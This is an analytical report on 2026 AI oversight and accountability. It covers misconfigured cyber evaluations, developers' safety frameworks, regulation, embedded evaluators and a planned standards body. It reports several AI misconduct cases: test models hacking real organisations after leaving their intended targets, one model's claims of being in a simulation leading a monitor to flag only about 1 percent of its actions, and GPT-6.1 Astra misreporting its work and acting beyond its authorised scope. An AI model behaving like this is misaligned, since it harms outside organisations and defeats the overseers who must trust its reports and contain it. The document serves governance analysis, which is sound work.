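The measure has serious weaknesses as a limit, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the values come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

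Perplexity can miss gains that matter a great deal for the failures of 2026. Persistence, tool use and cheating on hard tasks all depend partly on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at escaping a sandbox without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could need very different containment. Containment decisions would therefore have to rely mostly on the other evaluations, particularly tests of what a model does when it has tools and an obstacle in its way.

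OpenAI wants common standards partly because its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories were taking similar precautions. But the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Until those questions are settled, each developer would decide for itself whether its monitoring was good enough for it to continue.

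## Misconfigured cyber evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and Google: who was responsible for isolation

OpenAI ran both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the network that should have contained them, so OpenAI was clearly responsible for fixing the isolation. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer hires another firm to test its models. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached real organisations during tests involving one outside firm, Irregular, which measures how well unreleased models can carry out cyber attacks.

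The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had turned off safeguards for its tests, as OpenAI had in the Hugging Face case, so isolation was the main protection for everyone outside the tests.

### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day. On 27 July the company told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

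The search missed a set of test runs that had internet access, including a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Meta confirmed its incident after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta later said that the model had changed a website's database and that Meta's security team had reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

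Google took the longest to disclose its incident. It had known since late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, but confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal first reported it (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

| Developer | Date of test | Organisations reached | How the developer found out | Public disclosure |
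|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | 3 | Its own review | 30 July |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | Number undisclosed | Preparing transcripts for METR | Early September |
| Google | May | 3 | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Early July | 1 | Undisclosed, though Irregular says it notified all relevant developers in late July | 5 August |
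| OpenAI | Undisclosed | 1 | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |

The third column does not add up to a reliable total, because some organisations may be counted more than once. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address, and models from several of its customers targeted that company. Irregular has not published a count of incidents or victims.

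### Conflicting explanations

The companies disagree about what kind of mistake this was. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular". An unnamed source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different ideas of how the tests would run.

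Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says internet access was "unintentionally made available". It also argues that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct, telling Bloomberg that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and citing time pressure, according to EconoTimes.

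These explanations have different remedies. If there was a misunderstanding, the companies may never have agreed that the environment had to be sealed, and they needed a written requirement. If Irregular knew it had to seal the environment and didn't, they needed a test that it was sealed. Lahav's account is the most specific, and it is credible because it reflects badly on his own company, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding.

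Anthropic wrote the requirement in one place, the prompt, where it told Claude that it had no internet access, but a prompt cannot block a network connection. Anthropic's prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information.

### Who had which job

Irregular built the environment, and its engineers chose the fictional company's name. There is much less published information about the other jobs, and the table marks missing details as "Undisclosed".

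| Job | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Confirm isolation before the run | Undisclosed; Anthropic says careful checks of all internet routes would have helped | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Approve the run | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Watch the run | Undisclosed; Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
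| Tell the outside organisations | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Google says it made sure they knew |

Two members of the US Congress have asked about these gaps. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company governs decisions to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing the network logs. On 2 September he wrote that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question.

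Irregular was best placed to isolate an environment that it had built, and Meta's statement is probably accurate but incomplete. An open connection became dangerous only because a developer had supplied a model that could exploit it. Developers can refuse to hand over such a model until they have seen evidence that the environment is isolated. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a better starting point for a developer than blaming its supplier, but taken literally it would leave Irregular with no responsibility.

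### Why neither side noticed

An open connection did not stop the test from running and producing results. The developer could still learn what the model could do, and the evaluator still had a working exercise, so neither would find the fault unless somebody had made isolation a requirement with its own test.

Each side could also reasonably believe that the other had checked the isolation. A developer might assume that a specialist security firm had isolated its own environment, and the firm might assume that a customer who wanted isolation would have verified it. The Nimrod safety case went wrong in a similar way, with each organisation relying on another's work.

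Reading transcripts afterwards was a poor substitute for checking the isolation beforehand. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search belonged to the three incidents, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But the connection was open in many runs where the model never misused it, so one attempt to contact an outside server from inside the environment before the test began would probably have revealed the problem.

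The developers also had no way of learning from each other's tests. Nobody noticed Google's incidents in May, when a warning could have prevented Meta's in July. Once Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, the firm notified OpenAI within two days.

The public found out much more slowly. In early August, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Irregular would not say whether the same problem had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular had already told Google by then. In its August post, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation came a month later.

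Irregular treats all of these cases as one underlying issue, "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that Irregular's post gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. Without those details, a customer cannot tell whether Irregular has finished the work.

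### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused three kinds of work, and each had its own conditions for resuming:

- **Internal cyber evaluations** stopped briefly. They resumed after Anthropic had moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes, searched recent transcripts for escapes, and built a classifier that watches for attempts to leave the environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
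- **External cyber evaluations of unreleased models** resumed under a set of practices that Anthropic asked its partners to commit to.
- **Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments** stopped for several weeks. Most had restarted with a similar classifier by the end of August. Others were still waiting for a manual review or an improved classifier.

Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its old work. This security drive began in April, before anyone had found the incidents. The engineers were securing Anthropic's own systems, but the open connection was in another organization's. The company wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. At least one incident happened after the drive began, as Casar's letter dates it to June.

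Under the practices for partners, the test environment may by default connect to nothing outside except the interface to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. The last check is included because in at least two of the incidents, Claude turned to outside systems after failing to reach its intended target.

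Partners must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during a run. Network monitoring matters because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor classed the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. An alarm triggered by any outside connection would not depend on the model's stated reasoning. Anthropic says its new classifier reliably catches the behaviour in all the incidents, but as with OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, its designers already knew what to look for.

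### Why the model's restraint is not a barrier

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

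Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that it had reached a real company. It also reports that Google said no harm resulted and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. It is good that the model stopped, but three cases are far too few to show that it would stop reliably. A model that carried on 60 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of stopping three times in a row.

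One of Anthropic's models also stopped an attack on its own. When researchers reran that test from various points in the transcript, the model continued in most reruns, so evaluators should plan for a model that won't stop.

### What an agreement would have to state

Buyers of security tests know how to write contracts that list targets, excluded systems and conditions for stopping. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that such terms assume the environment works as both parties expect. It suggests that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", a record that lets an evaluator who later discovers a fault tell each customer which runs used the faulty configuration. Such records might have helped Anthropic find its fourth incident in the first search.

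The next table sets out terms that would cover the gap, with illustrative wording, and compares them with the practices Anthropic published in August.

| Term | Illustrative wording | Anthropic's published practices |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The test environment shall exchange no data with any outside machine except the model's interface. | Almost the same, as a default |
| Owner on each side | A named engineer at the evaluator answers for the network. A named manager at the developer answers for supplying a model with reduced safeguards. | No owners named |
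| Joint check before the run | Both owners watch a program inside the environment try every network route to a server that the developer controls. The run starts only if nothing arrives. | Verification before every evaluation, but no joint sign-off |
| Authority to stop | Either owner can end the run without asking the other. Restarting takes both. | A monitor ends the run and alerts a person |
| Duty to report | Each company tells the other about any breach within 24 hours, agrees who will notify outside organisations, and keeps configuration records for every run. | No reporting deadline |

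The evaluator would not have to show the developer its exercises for the joint check, so it could still design them independently. Both companies would need the power to stop the evaluation because they are not equals. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, and a firm on that schedule could find it hard to tell an important customer that the environment isn't ready. A contract that already allowed for the delay would make this easier.

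Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with customers. It also plans a white paper on good practice, which had no publication date as of early November. On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns. None of its four key actions covers how two companies should divide these duties. That division will matter more if developers keep the pledge they made at the White House in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

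Some tests need the internet, and for those a ban on outside connections is the wrong requirement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, and a small number of runs led to action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation work could resume around 1 October, after these changes. Anthropic's practices also allow internet access if the company and the evaluator determine that they can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its permitted scope. The practices don't define "reliably" or name who at either company can approve the exception.

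## Who signs off and who settles disputes at AI developers

Developers publish little about who can approve internet access for a single evaluation, but more about who can release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a public policy that identifies dangerous capabilities and sets conditions for developing or releasing models that have them. All three write their own requirements and can change them. They differ mainly in how clearly they identify the people who decide.

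### OpenAI's chief executive has the last word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The latest published version appears to be from April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two reports, one on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and one on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and may recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision, and its safety committee can review it and ask for reports.

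The advisory group is in a weak position if it disagrees with the chief executive. He or his designate appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". At NASA, a manager cannot accept a safety risk until the technical authorities agree that it is acceptable. OpenAI's arrangement makes one person clearly answerable, and the Nimrod programme had no such person. But that person also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, much as the shuttle programme manager answered for the launch schedule.

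Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how OpenAI is implementing it, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate reported violations. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This is a good provision because it lets staff find out whether leadership went against the advice. But unlike a NASA engineer, an OpenAI engineer who thinks a decision was dangerous even though it followed the rules has no stated right to take it up a level and receive reasons. OpenAI promises to record the advisory group's reasoning and, for major releases, to publish OpenAI's own reasoning, but it does not explicitly promise to disclose that the two differed.

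In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code. It refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides on a release.

The newer document is more specific about how the rules can change. Seven officers or groups, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose a change, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the board's safety committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The directors learn about these changes, but OpenAI does not need their consent to make them.

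The older framework also seems out of date. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. By OpenAI's own determination, Astra reached that level on 1 September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by late November. OpenAI had not promised the update, and its new requirements for training runs were much more detailed than the old text. But the approval process for its most dangerous model still comes from the older framework, which was written before OpenAI had a model at that level.

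OpenAI comes closest to naming approvers in its guidelines for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends against continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. Mowshowitz lists the senior approvers as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This arrangement is strong if each has a veto, but if two signatures are enough, the research lead and chief scientist could outvote the head of safety. Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff as approvers, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. The guidelines also provide for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

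### Two signatures at Anthropic, an unnamed body at Google DeepMind

Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. Requiring the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's adds a check if the officer is free to refuse. Jared Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he knew the models very well but had a stake in the research. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, added regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

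Google DeepMind has published the least about individual responsibility. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level, and allows general release only after the appropriate governance body finds that case adequate. The company applies similar reviews to some large internal deployments. It does not identify the person who would refuse a release or describe how an engineer could appeal against a release.

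| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases | A governance body |
| Decides | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same body |
| Can overrule | Board | Board | Not specified |
| Staff objections | Concerns about violations or implementation | Anonymous reports of non-compliance | No route in the framework |
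| Main record | The advisory group's decision and reasons | Risk reports | Safety case |
| Changes the requirements | Leadership, advised by the group | Board, after consulting an outside trust that elects some directors | The company |

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting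 on its work.

According to the *Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, unidentified researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. The published accounts attribute the decision to "OpenAI" or "the company". Jain explained the decision in public, and Sam Altman described it on television as part of the normal course of business, but neither fact shows who made it.

If the Preparedness Framework applied, the decision would have belonged to Altman or his designate. It's unclear whether it did, because neither honesty nor staying within scope is one of its three tracked capabilities. Both could still have been relevant under the framework, because OpenAI allows a developer team to argue that a highly capable model is safe partly because it reliably follows instructions. OpenAI's examples of evidence against that argument include lying to a user and trying to escape a container, so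 evidence that a model hid what it had done would have weakened the case for its safeguards. OpenAI may instead have applied a separate standard for product quality, which could have a different approver.

The public also doesn't know the tests, the scores or the limits, or whether OpenAI set those limits before it saw the results. Jain mentioned both a decline from the previous model and a bar, which could be different requirements. If the rule is that a model may not be worse than its predecessor, the next candidate only has to match GPT-6 Astra. A fixed limit might be stricter. There is no published account of whether the advisory group met, what it recommended, or whether anybody argued for releasing the model.

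Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that Jain described a balance between letting a model carry on by itself and "laziness", the industry's term for taking shortcuts instead of doing a thorough job. Training a model to persist can make it more useful but also more likely to exceed its instructions. A product team and a safety team could reasonably disagree about how persistent the model should be, and it would help to know which of them had the final say.

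OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and reuse the base model, with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Whoever approves the next version should ask for results from situations the training team has not seen.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that people inside a developer can stop a major product over alignment concerns. It put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic had just released a strong model. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a recent flagship to sell. Withholding a model after a year without a release would be better evidence of how much commercial pressure the process can withstand.

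### A pledge that its author withdrew

Seven months before OpenAI applied a requirement and accepted the consequences, Anthropic changed one that it expected to become too burdensome. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if a model's capabilities got ahead of the safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

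Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most capable models. Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. The company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

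Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, replied in the same article that the change showed how poorly methods for assessing and reducing risk were keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without a firm threshold, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses*.

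Anthropic's argument is strongest for risks that depend on the whole industry. If five companies are about to build a model that can help make a pathogen, one company's restraint may not prevent much harm. The argument is much weaker for harm a developer causes directly, because a competitor's carelessness does not justify Anthropic letting its own agents break into someone else's website during a test. A better revision might have kept an unconditional pause for containment failures and made only the other pauses depend on what competitors do.

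Since 2025, OpenAI has had a related exception under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

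Anthropic could have kept the pledge and granted itself a waiver when it needed one. Someone would then have had to sign a document naming the model, the missing safeguard and the competitor. Changing the policy in advance is more candid than keeping a promise a company doesn't intend to honour, but it means no executive has to defend a particular exception.

Anthropic has continued to pause some work voluntarily since dropping the pledge. According to InfoCom, it stopped evaluations and some training environments in the summer and later delayed preliminary training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident. Without the pledge, pauses depend on the company's judgement, and employees who want one have a weaker text to cite.

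### Four jobs in the EU's code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) separates responsibilities more clearly than the companies' frameworks do. Its signatories agree to assign four jobs concerning "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another suitable independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
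- **Ownership:** executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research or product, are responsible for managing it. They assign parts of the job to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them. This person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements work, with outside help where appropriate.

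The head of research is a sensible owner for a training environment's risks because they have the budget and authority to fix the environment. The ban on one person both owning and monitoring a risk would have ruled out some of the overlapping roles at NASA before the Columbia accident. By the same standard, the head of safety is the most suitable of OpenAI's three training approvers to monitor the other two.

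The code could still cause confusion, because it doesn't require companies to publish the names of the people who do these jobs and doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. In its public framework, OpenAI identifies the Irish company's board as the overseer for EU purposes but doesn't identify who holds the other three jobs. That document is only a summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the code, so the full version may well identify them.

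Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must demonstrate it another way. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. A company that promises to assign the four jobs and leaves one unfilled therefore risks a fine, although the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act itself.

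### American laws and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their internal governance and any use of outside assessors. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and may not punish them for using it. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a named owner for each safety requirement, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a process in which its chief executive approves everything.

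New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it too relies mainly on disclosure. These laws make it harder for a company to quietly abandon a requirement it has published, but the company can still change the requirement.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory could choose a lenient auditor or not appoint one.

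In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new products until a third party had approved its safety standards, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the entire industry. A court order could bind a company in a way that the accord can't, but a judge would need to find a competent third party and decide what it should approve. Mowshowitz also thinks that Uthmeier's filing combines many different complaints about ChatGPT.

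### What insiders know and outsiders can refuse

The best argument for internal approval is that insiders know more about the system. OpenAI's staff can inspect unfinished models, read private messages about a failed test, and ask the engineer who wrote a grader what it does. An outsider with a finished report may not know what to ask, a problem that the shuttle's safety staff had even inside NASA.

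How quickly a decision has to be made also matters. Someone who sees an agent reach the internet should be able to stop it without first convening an outside panel. Even a release decision can come too soon for an ordinary assessment to finish. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of its predecessor, but one of the assessments it has since commissioned takes four months.

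Those advantages do not help if the insiders have a reason to give the wrong answer. Executives lose sales and investors when they delay a model, and their staff depend on them for jobs. Outside approvers are freer to refuse, provided the developer doesn't choose them, pay them and control what they see.

The need for speed justifies internal control over stopping work much more than over resuming it. An on-call engineer can stop a run at three in the morning, and a slower, more independent group can decide the next day whether to restart it. Waivers and changes to a requirement also seldom need a decision within the hour. Developers could therefore keep internal control over stopping and still give outsiders a say in these slower decisions.

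### Embedded evaluators

Embedding outside evaluators in a company is meant to combine independence with inside knowledge. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models, tests and monitoring.

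The agreements give these organisations much more access than the public has, but less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Terms |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |
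| METR | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; scope of the monitoring assessment not yet settled |
| Transluce | Six weeks; may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo obtained some useful protections. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

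But Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). These limits matter most for questions about decisions. An assessor can learn from model checkpoints that a model deceives its users, but not whether an executive ignored a warning about it.

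Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had seen outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after a public promise of employee-like access. By his account, nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had dismissed the three ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz points out that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

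OpenAI answers that there are no established standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Limited pilots are a reasonable start, especially when outsiders get access to valuable code, and Mowshowitz considers the arrangement better than nothing. But none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an independent approver would most need to know. A second stage with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would at least include information on how test results affect release decisions.

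### An audit of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which came out before any of these agreements, is more ambitious. It argues that outsiders should examine a developer's whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff. An auditor with that access could have established who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and whether the limits were set before the results came in.

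They propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, gives auditors more private information and a wider view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between the first and second, with deep access on a few technical questions but little view of how the company is run.

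The proposal deals sensibly with two problems from earlier cases. Auditors could set their own criteria, so a developer could not choose only tests it expected to pass. Each conclusion would come with the assumptions behind it and would lapse when one of them stopped being true. For instance, a finding that a sandbox was secure would expire when a more capable model began to use it.

Independence is harder to arrange because companies usually pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between the industry and audit work. They would also look for other ways to pay auditors, create a body to supervise them, and standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. They mainly compare AI auditing to financial auditing, which has itself needed such a supervisor. Many of the paper's contributors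 work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have both expertise and an interest in a larger market for assessments.

Under this proposal, an auditor verifies and reports, and someone else decides how to respond. If the report goes to a chief executive who may release the model anyway, the audit mainly informs that decision. The audit would have more force if a board, an insurer or a government required a satisfactory report before giving the developer something it wanted.

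### The standards body that three developers are planning

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two companies on a common standards body. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, at first without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They took the idea partly from the American financial industry, where a self-regulatory organisation oversees brokers, but that organisation works under a government regulator.

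SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA's planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would share that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

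A shared requirement would have a clear advantage over Anthropic's old pledge. If three companies have to meet the same condition before training a more capable model, none of them can point to the other two as a reason to drop it, and none can change the text alone. But the three could still agree to weaken a requirement that had become inconvenient for all of them, with no outside approver to stop them.

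The candidates under discussion show how small the pool of qualified people is. They include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but both have conflicts of interest. SAFA would accredit assessors, METR is assessing OpenAI's models, and the foundation's board oversees OpenAI. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. These conflicts can be managed if people step aside from particular decisions, and the rules for stepping aside should exist before the first accreditation.

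Another difficulty is that Meta is not expected to be covered in the first round. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and would rather each company take responsibility for its own products. Some critics also fear that the founders could write standards that keep out smaller competitors, particularly developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, since companies sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new group.

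OpenAI has committed to building voluntary standards with or without government support. The founders could make SAFA more than another adviser by agreeing that members must get SAFA's consent before waiving a shared requirement, and that SAFA will publish each waiver with the reason and an expiry date. The functions reported so far don't include this power.
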